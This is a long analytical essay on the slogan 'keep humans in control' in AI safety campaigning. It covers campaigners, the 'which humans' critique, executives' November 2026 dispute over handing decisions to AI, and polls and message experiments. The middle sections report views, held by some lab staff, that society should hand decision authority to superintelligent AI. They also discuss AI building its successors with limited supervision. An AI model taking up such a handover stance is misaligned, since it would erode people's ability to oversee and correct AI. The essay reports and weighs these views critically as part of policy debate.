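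Direct campaigners also try to reach the public. ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but one video it paid another creator to make received 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel that drew 1.8 million views. These figures show that a blunt message can reach a large audience, but they do not show whether it persuades people. Green told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

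Direct messages about catastrophic risk may not always suit lawmakers. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy works on fairness and accountability, complained that funding for opposing AI camps had polarised the field. She said that policymakers now either embraced AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resisted it. ControlAI's cross-party support suggests that this has been less of a problem in Britain, but that could change if a party leader made opposition to "doomers" a matter of loyalty.

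Broad campaigns may also not have time to explain superintelligence to their supporters later if it could arrive before 2029. Humans in Control hopes for presidential action in early 2029, which leaves a couple of years to teach new volunteers about superintelligence. But the AI Security Institute told Burnham that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning.

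The division of labour would be failing if broad campaigns made the work of direct campaigns harder. For example, MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement might refuse to vote for a ban because the government had already promised to keep humans in control. Their speeches and votes on future bills would be evidence of this. It would also be a bad sign if people recruited by broad petitions wrote to their MPs only about children and jobs, because MPs could reasonably conclude that voters had little interest in superintelligence.

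Campaigners could test this by asking people who had signed a broad petition to write to their MPs in favour of a ban. As a rough benchmark, the about 50,000 British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists. If Ekō's British signers wrote in favour of a ban at a similar rate, the broad message would be helping the direct one. If hardly any did, ControlAI would have little reason to count on them when a bill came to a vote.

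## The objection that "humans" leaves out which humans

A ban on superintelligence would leave most of today's AI in use, with people still in control of it. Some critics ask which people. When a police force scans every face on a high street, its officers control the cameras. When an insurer's claims software follows its instructions, the insurer controls the software. Both cases satisfy "humans in control", although the passers-by and the policyholders are not in control. Making the software follow instructions more reliably would only help the police and the insurer do what they were already doing.

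Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Myers West thinks the push to put AI everywhere gives these companies and their leaders "new kinds of power that go way beyond just deepening their pockets". If she is right, checking one hiring tool for bias misses much of the harm, because employers and job applicants both come to depend on the tool's supplier. Kak adds that changing government policy won't work without also building power from below, so campaigners need to show people how AI affects their material lives.

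Other critics focus on people who never chose to use AI. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, writes that technology is "used by us, but it's also used on us", and that people are frustrated at having no say in how it develops. The institute she leads at King's College London surveyed the British public about resistance to AI, and 70% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. A job applicant who deletes the chatbot from her phone still can't opt out of the software that screens her application. Devlin thinks people can still push back, for example through boycotts, lawsuits, protests and letters to MPs.

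On 28 February 2026 a coalition of campaign groups marched in London, targeting the offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. They wanted AI to be "democratically controlled by the public", according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). They proposed binding citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people whose decisions the government would have to carry out. They also called for a global pause on frontier research. The two demands could conflict, since a binding assembly might vote against a pause. The marchers could answer that a pause would give an assembly time to decide.

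In its petition *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI*, the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group asks the government to ban some automated decisions instead of supervising them. The ban would cover software that claims to predict crime or assess someone's risk of offending, and AI that makes decisions about asylum, immigration, welfare, policing or essential public services. Giving a caseworker a veto over welfare software would not be enough. But the petition doesn't define "make decisions", so a benefits office could argue that its software only makes recommendations. The ban on predicting crime doesn't have this gap, because it covers the assessment itself. For other uses of AI, Open Rights Group wants transparency and the power to challenge the results.

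The "which humans" objection applies most clearly to AI that somebody can control. Keep The Future Human argues against building superintelligence, which it says "we absolutely will not control". If so, once superintelligence existed, it would hardly matter whether a company or a citizens' assembly had ordered it. But it would still matter who decided whether to build it, and companies now make that decision.

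### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Companies that want to build superintelligence also promise to keep humans in control. On 6 November 2025, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman. Fortune (2025) reported that an agreement with OpenAI had previously barred Microsoft from pursuing its own human-level AI and limited the size of the models it could train. *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025) describes the team's mission as building "the safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control".

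Suleyman's longer essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), gives the phrase some content. He wants AI that always serves people, has real limits on its autonomy and tends to specialise in one area. His main example is medicine, where a Microsoft system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. This preference for specialised AI helps explain how he could later sign the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a conditional ban on superintelligence, since AI that is superhuman only at diagnosis does not outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Still, "tends to" leaves Microsoft room to build something more general.

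Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee that superintelligence was safe. He also asks whether AI's builders are working for AI or for humanity, "and who gets to judge?" He answers that Microsoft believes humans matter more than AI and welcomes oversight, but he doesn't name a body that could overrule the company. A patient could get an excellent diagnosis from Microsoft's system and still have no say over its price or what happens to her records.

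### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" that AI will inevitably take more and more control of companies and governments. He said people in the industry share this view whether or not they think the outcome is good. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he said (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In November OpenAI published a version of the lecture on its website, titled *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

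Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes meeting a man from one of the big AI laboratories who held the view Ball was criticising. He told her that he saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligent AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. This wasn't his preferred outcome, but he feared extinction more. Teslo, who had just moved to San Francisco, found that many people there saw handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better possibilities.

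Other executives soon spoke out against such a handover. On 22 November, after an Anthropic employee announced a mathematical breakthrough achieved with the company's model Claude, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him as saying that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for people's control over their future was "a terrible sales pitch".

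Neither man named Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that they were resisting a common view inside the company that humanity should give superintelligent AI some power to make decisions. Unnamed sources told her that some employees thought people would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. The reasoning was that once AI is demonstrably better than anyone at preventing disasters or curing disease, it is irrational, and perhaps unethical, for people to insist on making the decisions themselves. The example was self-driving cars, which people should use if they are safer than human drivers.

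Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

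Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought society might need to slow some uses of AI to protect jobs, and might want limits on AI building its own successors.

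Axios stood by its report, and both sides could be right. "Free will" was in the headline, but Mills attributed to the employees the narrower view that people should hand over some decisions. Amodei accepts that for some tasks. His distinction is also hard to apply to institutions. Deciding one benefit claim looks like a task, but software that decides a million claims is applying a policy, and the people who wrote the law may not know what that policy is.

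Amodei then accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Suleyman agreed with Amodei about the slogans, although Suleyman's own team had a similar one in its mission.

The criticism also applies to Anthropic. Amodei wrote that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously", but did not specify how much autonomy would be too much. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. According to the filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and each version of Claude speeds up work on the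 next.

The companies had commercial reasons to care how they sounded. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their initial price on the day of the dispute. Mills reported that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing over decisions was adding to a public backlash.

### Democratic control and who decides to build

The executives argued mostly about people and machines, and much less about which people should be in control. Amodei said more about this than Wang or Altman did in their remarks, saying he wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". In response, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that any such process would have to begin with whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour. He writes that nobody voted for that, and he doubts that any public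 would. Anthropic once worked with a non-profit to consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, similarly accuses AI companies of deploying very dangerous technology without people's consent.

In September a CBS interviewer asked Amodei if he would hand the technology over to the government. He replied that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He preferred joint oversight by several democratically elected governments, which he said would take years to set up. His worry about government abuse is reasonable, but Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2027. If both estimates are right, the AI could arrive before the oversight is in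 place.

Lovely is asking for something unusual, since no country held a referendum on cars or the internet before companies built them. Elected legislatures can already ban superintelligence. Ball defended this way of governing in an earlier interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, saying that democratic governments are meant to react to what people want. Reacting works well for harms people can see and reverse, but badly for a system that nobody can switch off. Ball himself worried about imbalances of power if AI companies came to be worth $50 trillion, and a company that large might be able to block a government's reaction.

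A promise of oversight can involve little public power. At the White House on 29 September, executives of the largest AI companies and Donald Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on internal controls. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, explains that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority will receive reports or impose penalties. People would be overseeing AI under this commitment, but they would be company directors, who answer chiefly to shareholders.

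Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by promising outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, welcome the promise but consider it insufficient. The laboratories would still hire the evaluators and decide which risks are unacceptable, so a rival company or government would have little reason to trust the results. They compare the AI race to a hunt in which the hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter will stay if he trusts the others to stay, but will otherwise leave to catch a hare for himself. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of companies and national governments, as a witness that every side could trust. Unlike the London marchers' assembly, it would have no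 single government to carry out its decisions.

### What the phrase still rules out

Since almost everyone in these arguments supports human control, their positions are easier to compare by what they would forbid.

| Who | Would rule out | Would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Open Rights Group | AI decisions about asylum, welfare and policing | Other uses, if people can challenge the results |
| London marchers | Frontier research during a global pause | AI under the public's democratic control |
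| Wang | AI that improves itself without constraint | Superintelligence that gives people more agency |
| Altman | A gradual handover of society to AI | More capable AI under human control and international oversight |
| Amodei | Government by AI, and AI building frontier models fully autonomously | Automating many tasks from start to finish |
| Suleyman | Unlimited AI with a high degree of autonomy | Very capable AI for areas such as medicine |

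The executives all reject rule by AI, and so do people who want superintelligence banned. This shared position excludes views that some people hold, because the laboratory employee Teslo met was resigned to such rule, and some at Anthropic apparently favour part of it. Someone who says "keep humans in control" also has trouble defending AI that improves itself without supervision. But neither Wang nor Amodei has specified how much supervision would be enough, so a company could keep one engineer in the process and claim to comply.

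"Keeping humans in control" is compatible with building superintelligence, if its makers think they can control it. It is also compatible with the police cameras, the insurer's refusals and an employer's decision to replace its staff, because people are in charge of all of them. The marchers and Open Rights Group want to stop some of these things, but they need to make further demands to do so.

Executives and their critics both object to talk of inevitability. Devlin says it hides the choices people make, Ball detests "the sense of inevitability", and Wang calls it "lazy thinking". Devlin argues that if AI is a choice, the public should be able to refuse it, while Wang wants the industry to choose a better way of building superintelligence. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman told the DealBook summit a gradual handover was a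 "terrible idea". He ruled out one outcome but did not offer the public a way to stop OpenAI.

### The Declaration's separate theme on power

Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* can reply that it already covers this in its theme on concentration of power, which includes a call for democratic support. Disobedient machines and overly powerful owners are different dangers, so it makes sense to address them separately. Anthony Aguirre, who opened the meeting that settled the text, also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition. The coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations, complains on its website that "a handful of corporations wants to decide your future".

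This is a good defence of the document but a weaker defence of the phrase, because politicians and companies can use the phrase without the theme. For example, Andy Burnham proposes guardrails to make AI do what people want, which could describe a face-recognition system that follows a police chief's orders. Several of the campaign petitions avoid this problem by blaming "tech billionaires" outright. WeMove Europe's title, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!*, clearly excludes billionaires from the people AI should serve.

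The Declaration also does not settle what to do when its two aims conflict. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe, and proposes "delivering superintelligence to everyone". That might spread power more widely, but it would make a dangerous system much harder to stop. Central control would make stopping it easier but give great power to whoever ran the controls. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, rejects the industry's framing of this choice. For instance, if Meta gave everyone superintelligence, it might still own the data centres the system ran on.

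A ban on superintelligence avoids part of the conflict, since nobody would own a superintelligence. Somebody would still have to enforce the ban, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that its enforcement plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse. The principles on democratic support are therefore most useful if they also apply to the enforcers, which would require rules on who appoints them, who can overrule them and when their powers expire.

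Even a short text can require people's consent. The 30-word statement of October 2025 made strong public support a condition of lifting its proposed ban, but it did not specify which public. A vote in the United States would give people elsewhere no say over a system that could affect them just as much.

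## Does the phrase recruit? Polls and message tests

In polls, large majorities support "keeping humans in control", and campaigners cite this as a sign that the phrase could build a movement. But people can agree with a statement without caring much about it, or care about it without acting. A campaign to change the law needs some of them to act, for instance by signing a petition, writing to an MP or joining a march. If the phrase's advantage is its broad appeal, more people should act after hearing about human control than after hearing about extinction, jobs or children.

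### What voters agree with

The best-known figures come from the organisation that led the drafting of the Pro-Human AI Declaration. When it published the text in March 2026, Hardin announced that one principle had more support than any other: 83% of Americans backed the statement "Humanity must remain in control of AI". The rule that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI came second, at 77%. The announcement gives no sample size or polling date.

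On a separate page, the Future of Life Institute describes an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters that it ran on 19 and 20 February 2026. The institute weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and adjusted them for performance on attention checks, some of which asked about politicians and policies that do not exist. The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size, so the poll is roughly as precise as a random sample of 435 people. That is precise enough to show a large majority, but differences of two or three points between principles mean little.

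Both sets of figures probably come from this one survey, because the result on exploiting children is 77% in each and the wording matches. But the rankings differ. The poll page does not list the statement reported at 83%, and the principle with the most support there, at 85%, is that humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI systems. Two other principles, that powerful systems need an off-switch and that companies must describe their products honestly, have 83% support each. More than four in five voters evidently agree with some version of human control, but the claim that "Humanity must remain in control of AI" came first is unreliable.

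Campaigners also say that voters prefer human control to speed by 8 to 1. That figure comes from a question about two opposing visions, in which 80% of people chose one and 10% chose the other. The losing vision was of fast progress with few rules, in which markets decide what works. The winning vision combined human control with promises that AI would not replace people, that society would prevent concentrated power, that children, relationships and privacy would be protected, and that companies would be accountable for harm. A voter who cared only about privacy therefore had good reason to choose it.

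Another pair of statements was more directly about control. Of the respondents, 77% preferred that AI stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop systems when necessary, while 11% preferred to give AI more independence for the sake of speed and scale.

Most voters on both sides chose the broader vision, including 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's. But few people would reject these statements, because hardly anyone wants a machine that nobody can stop, and "speed and scale" offers an ordinary voter nothing in return for the risk. A politician who opposed regulation would talk about medical treatments, cheaper services or staying ahead of China. Voters also rated the individual principles without seeing any argument against them, and survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given.

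Support for caution remains fairly strong in other polls that mention a trade-off. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development. Wiblin's *Feel powerless about AI risk* (2026) reports that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia want more careful development even if it reduces America's lead over China. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, which combines focus groups with a survey of 2,774 British adults, made people choose between safety and economic opportunity on six policy questions. It also reports overwhelming support for more active regulation.

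Support for having a person make each decision looks weaker. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a question that made British adults weigh accurate AI against explainable decisions. They generally preferred explanations, but only 31% wanted humans to make and explain the decisions. This is compatible with the American result, because a person can want the power to stop a system without wanting a human to do its work. A campaign therefore can't treat support for "human control" as support for having a person decide every case.

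The principle on superintelligence is the most useful one for judging the broad phrase. In the February survey, 69% agreed with the Declaration's conditional ban and 9% disagreed. Support for the ban was 16 points lower than support for being able to override AI. These totals imply that at least 54% of voters agreed with both principles, and that between 16% and 31% agreed with the override but not the ban.

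A campaign gains that last group by asking for human control in general. The group is a substantial share of the electorate, but also the share most likely to leave when somebody proposes the ban. The ban has a large majority without them, so these figures don't show that campaigners need the broader wording to win agreement. The figures also don't show how voters would respond to a warning about extinction, which is a reason for the ban and not part of it.

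### How much people care

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, writes that most people already believe AI is advancing dangerously fast, but "it isn't yet extremely important to them". He argues that if the issue became one of a country's top two or three priorities, its government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty.

The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI and has endorsed the Declaration, tried to measure this. In June 2025 it surveyed nationally representative samples of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. This was the survey in which AI ranked low among the problems people considered important, but they worried more when they considered how it might affect something they already valued. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom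 work for Seismic, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

Sources give conflicting accounts of what Seismic found about public concern over loss of control. The LessWrong post says that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it has held steady at around 60%, citing Seismic's survey and a 2023 British government survey.

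The figure of around 60% is the better estimate for 2025, since it comes from people at the organisation that ran the survey. A single round of interviews in June 2025 can't show a fall over two years, so anyone claiming one must have compared it with an earlier survey, which may have used different questions or covered different countries. The claim that concern held steady has the same problem, because it compares a survey of Britain with a survey of five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that some other polls suggest declining concern about AI harms. There is no good evidence here that concern about losing control has collapsed, and little that it has held steady.

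It is also unclear what people were worried about. The LessWrong post reports another Seismic result, that 70% want humans kept in control of decisions. Neither percentage shows how many people had superintelligence in mind.

National averages may matter less to a campaign than the views of people who are inclined to act, so Seismic looked for such people. It gave respondents 15 pairs of opposite statements and asked them to place themselves between the two. Its analysts used principal component analysis, which combines overlapping answers into a few underlying dimensions, and then sorted people into 20 groups with similar attitudes. They picked out five groups that were more worried about AI, or more exposed to it at work, and also more likely than average to take civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with two of them, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians".

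This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, and it shows a weakness in national polls of slogans. A phrase that 80% of adults accept could recruit fewer volunteers than one that appeals strongly to 5%. However, the groups are based on people's own reports of what they do, which may be inaccurate, and Seismic has not shown that "humans in control" appeals to these groups in particular.

### Making people choose between messages

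If people agree with nearly every warning about AI, a pollster can learn more by making them choose. Trippenbach and colleagues did this with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

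Their technique is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answers 15 questions. Each question shows four of the 18 messages, selected at random, and the respondent picks the most compelling and the least compelling. That makes 60 showings in all, so each respondent sees each message a little over three times on average, and each theme about ten times.

The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. If a message appeared 1,000 times and people picked it as best 400 times and as worst 150 times, it would score 0.25. A score of zero means people picked it as best and worst equally often. The advantage over an ordinary rating is that people have to choose between messages, so they can't rate all 18 as excellent.

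Messages about jobs did best overall, and those about children also did well. The messages about children scored most consistently, which suggests that campaigners could word them in several ways without weakening them. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and people were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

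The result for weapons complicates the usual conclusion that warnings of catastrophe don't persuade people. At least some Americans will listen to a warning about mass death when the cause is familiar, and people already know that weapons of mass destruction exist and what they do. This theme appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that international tensions at the time increased its appeal.

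A theme's score also depends on which three messages represent it. One of the mental health messages was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People disliked it so much that without it, the theme's average would have been zero rather than negative. The existential risk theme's score likewise depends on only three messages.

None of the six themes was human control, so the study doesn't show that messages should start with control, though it is good evidence against starting with extinction. Advocates of a broad message sometimes treat these two claims as the same. Control might have done as well as jobs, because it covers them, or as badly as extinction, because it is abstract. MaxDiff scores also show only people's relative preferences among these 18 messages, so the lowest-scoring message could still persuade many people if they heard no other.

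Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people are not good at. Trippenbach and colleagues found in their focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of political action as the answer. Participants tended to see retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. A message about jobs could therefore do best in a message test and still lead few people to write to Congress.

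A study of climate messages gives a stronger reason for caution. When Shreedhar and colleagues asked people what would motivate them, people said they wanted a gentle and polite message. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports that when the researchers tested this on 350,000 people, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better. If Americans are equally mistaken about what moves them on AI, the six themes could rank differently when people are asked to sign a real petition.

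### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements, set out to fill this gap. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where researchers raise money for projects, it describes a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern about AI and the small number of people who act on it. The group planned to recruit about 1,600 participants in Britain and the same number in the United States. It would give them information about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and measure their actions as well as their intentions.

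The British trial of March 2026 was larger, with 3,467 adults. The researchers preregistered the trial and randomly assigned what people read, so differences in the text could explain differences in willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harm ranked highest on an index of willingness to act, with a score of 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction, which came last, 14. This appears to be the British study that Andrew Ng mentioned in his letter.

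The index compares the harms with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, or that a warning about extinction discouraged everyone else. The post gives no score for loss of control, and the examples in the lab's proposal don't include it as a separate harm.

More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Signing is better evidence of motivation than a stated intention, although it is easy for someone already at a screen answering questions about AI. Comparing the messages would require the signing rate for each harm, because the overall figure doesn't show whether readers of the extinction text were less likely to sign than the rest.

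Extinction nevertheless came last in both this trial and the American test, even though the researchers, countries and methods differed. Its weakness as an opening message is therefore the most reliable finding in this research. The order of the other themes is less certain. Jobs came first in the United States but well behind the environment in Britain, and the American researchers did not test the environment.

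The lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were more willing to act when the harm was already happening and when they were concerned about others, especially anyone they felt responsible for. These are associations, so making an audience angrier would not necessarily produce more signatures. But they suggest that "Keep humans in control" might struggle on its own because it names no culprit, no date for the danger and no victim.

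A campaigner can supply what is missing with a story. If a benefits office cut off a disabled man because of a software error, readers have someone to be angry with and someone to help, and the harm has already happened. The story could then end with the demand that "humans must stay in control". If people signed, the story might have persuaded them more than the phrase did, and an experiment would have to separate the two effects.

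The harm that frightens people most may not be the one that gets them to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports research by the same lab in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but environmental damage scored highest on willingness to act. Data centres may explain part of this, since residents can object to one near their homes, whereas it is hard to know what an ordinary person should do about autonomous weapons.

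### When support does not lead to action

The clearest evidence that attitudes and action can change independently comes from *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on a principle about as popular as human control of AI. In Britain, 83% of people agree that everyone should be able to protest about issues they care about, but few act when the government restricts protest.

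The researchers, who also work at Social Change Lab, randomly assigned each of 3,493 British adults a short text to read. Some read about protest as a basic right under threat, and others about unfair punishments, companies using the courts to stop protests, or police powers that could be turned on any cause. Another group read about protests that had succeeded, and a comparison group read something unrelated. The researchers wrote more than 30 texts for each approach so that the results wouldn't depend on the wording of any one text.

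All five approaches made people more supportive of protest rights, and three made them say they were more willing to act. Only the examples of successful protests increased the share who clicked through to sign a real petition or contact their MP, by about two percentage points. Those examples had the smallest effect on attitudes, so they would have ranked last in a poll that measured only opinions.

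The text about a basic right under threat is the closest to "keep humans in control", because both ask people to defend something valuable that they supposedly already have. Although the principle is popular and campaigners for protest rights rely on this argument most, the text made people no more willing to act than the unrelated text did. People may respond differently to AI, which is newer and which many already distrust.

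Ostarek and colleagues estimate that two changes explain about 63% of the successful texts' effect. Readers became more confident that protest could make a difference, and more likely to think the new laws could affect them personally. Before the experiment, 73% of the public thought protest rarely or never made a difference, so there was plenty of room for confidence to rise.

FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It advises campaigners not to begin with AI as an unstoppable force beyond human control, and not to present its harms as inevitable. It recommends starting with justice and the idea that technology should make society fairer. This guidance covers AI's social effects in general and does not test the phrase, but it suggests that wording about control can either encourage or discourage people. For example, "We are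 losing control" may leave listeners thinking that it is already too late, while "We can still decide whether to build this" gives them something to do.

Real-world events are harder to interpret than experiments. The LessWrong post contrasts the London march of February 2026, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The post takes this as confirmation that the risk of extinction mobilises few people. But signing a petition takes less effort than marching through London in winter, and the petitioners had a specific decision to influence.

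The march also drew people with concerns other than extinction. Transformer reports that PauseAI organised it with a new group, Pull the Plug, and that many marchers were worried about the environment or creative work. PauseAI's previous London protest, eight months earlier, had attracted only a few dozen people. The larger turnout fits the view that a broad coalition brings in supporters, but interest in AI was also growing, and nobody knows how many would have come to another protest by PauseAI alone. The marchers were also united by a more specific message than human control. "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down," PauseAI's chief executive told the crowd.

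### Control against extinction

The table sets out what each study can contribute to a comparison between the two messages.

| Study | What people did | Human control | Extinction or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Chose between statements and rated principles | 77% preferred it to more independence for AI | 69% agreed with a conditional ban on superintelligence |
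| Seismic Foundation, June 2025 | Answered questions about their concerns | 70% wanted humans in control of decisions | Around 60% worried about loss of control |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | Picked the most and least compelling messages | Not a theme | Lowest of six themes |
| Social Change Lab, March 2026 | Read about harms and could sign a petition | No reported score | 14, against 100 for the environment |

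None of these polls and message tests compares a message about human control with one about extinction by counting who acts on each. The percentages for control come from opinion questions, while the poor results for extinction come from tests of motivation, so together they don't show that control is the more effective message. Extinction might also get a large majority if pollsters asked whether companies should avoid causing it.

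The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about extinction, keeping humans in control, or something unrelated, with many versions of each text. The texts about keeping humans in control would need at least two forms, one about everyday decisions and one about superintelligence, because the phrase covers both. Everyone would then be invited to sign the same real petition. A few weeks later, the researchers could invite the signers to write to a politician, which would show whether either message had recruited people who were still willing to act.

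The main difficulty would be getting a large enough sample. Suppose 25% of people sign after seeing one message and 30% after seeing the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 1,250 people per message. If the second figure were 27%, a two-point difference like the one in the protest experiment, they would need about 7,500. A trial as large as Social Change Lab's that split its participants among several harms could easily miss a difference that would bring a national campaign tens of thousands of extra signatures.

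Campaigns can reach enough people through advertising to test which messages recruit. In early 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, a campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin says the institute will spend up to $8 million on it. If the institute randomly varied whether its online ads warned about loss of human control, harm to children or extinction, and sent everyone to the same petition, it could find out which warnings recruit people.

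## Does concern about everyday decisions carry over to catastrophe?

Suppose a man who has never thought about superintelligence signs a petition about automated benefit decisions. He helps reduce catastrophic risk only if his worry about those decisions makes him more willing to support measures against losing control of AI altogether. It might have that effect, or it might take up the attention he has for AI and make superintelligence seem even less urgent. He might also hold both worries without either affecting the other.

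### From one office to a whole country

The closest measure of the everyday meaning of control comes from an experiment on government offices. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) use principal-agent theory, which covers what happens when someone hands a task to a party they cannot fully monitor. They expect three difficulties when a state hands tasks to AI. Officials may be unable to tell how the system reaches its decisions (assessability). They may lose the staff and skills needed to take the work back (dependency). Citizens may also have no practical way to challenge a decision (contestability).

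The researchers tested this on 1,198 British adults with a factorial survey experiment, in which people judge written scenarios whose details vary at random. Each person read three descriptions of public services in their own country, covering tax returns, welfare applications and bail. Each description came in one of five versions. In one, people did the work slowly and with some mistakes. In another, AI did it faster and more consistently. The other three repeated these benefits and added a paragraph about one of the difficulties.

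The welfare texts describe much the same decline as in the imaginary benefits office that reorganised around a fraud model. In the dependency version, the agency has laid off so many officials that nobody can find out why the AI makes errors on claims from self-employed people. In the contestability version, overworked staff approve most decisions without properly reviewing them, and AI also handles the first appeal. In the assessability version, the developer keeps its rules secret and rejected applicants receive a standard letter.

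After each text, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with two statements about losing control and two about trusting the government.

| Version | Sense of losing control | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 4.14 | 3.21 |
| AI, benefits only | 4.50 | 3.71 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 5.43 | 2.70 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | 5.36 | 2.76 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 5.43 | 2.66 |

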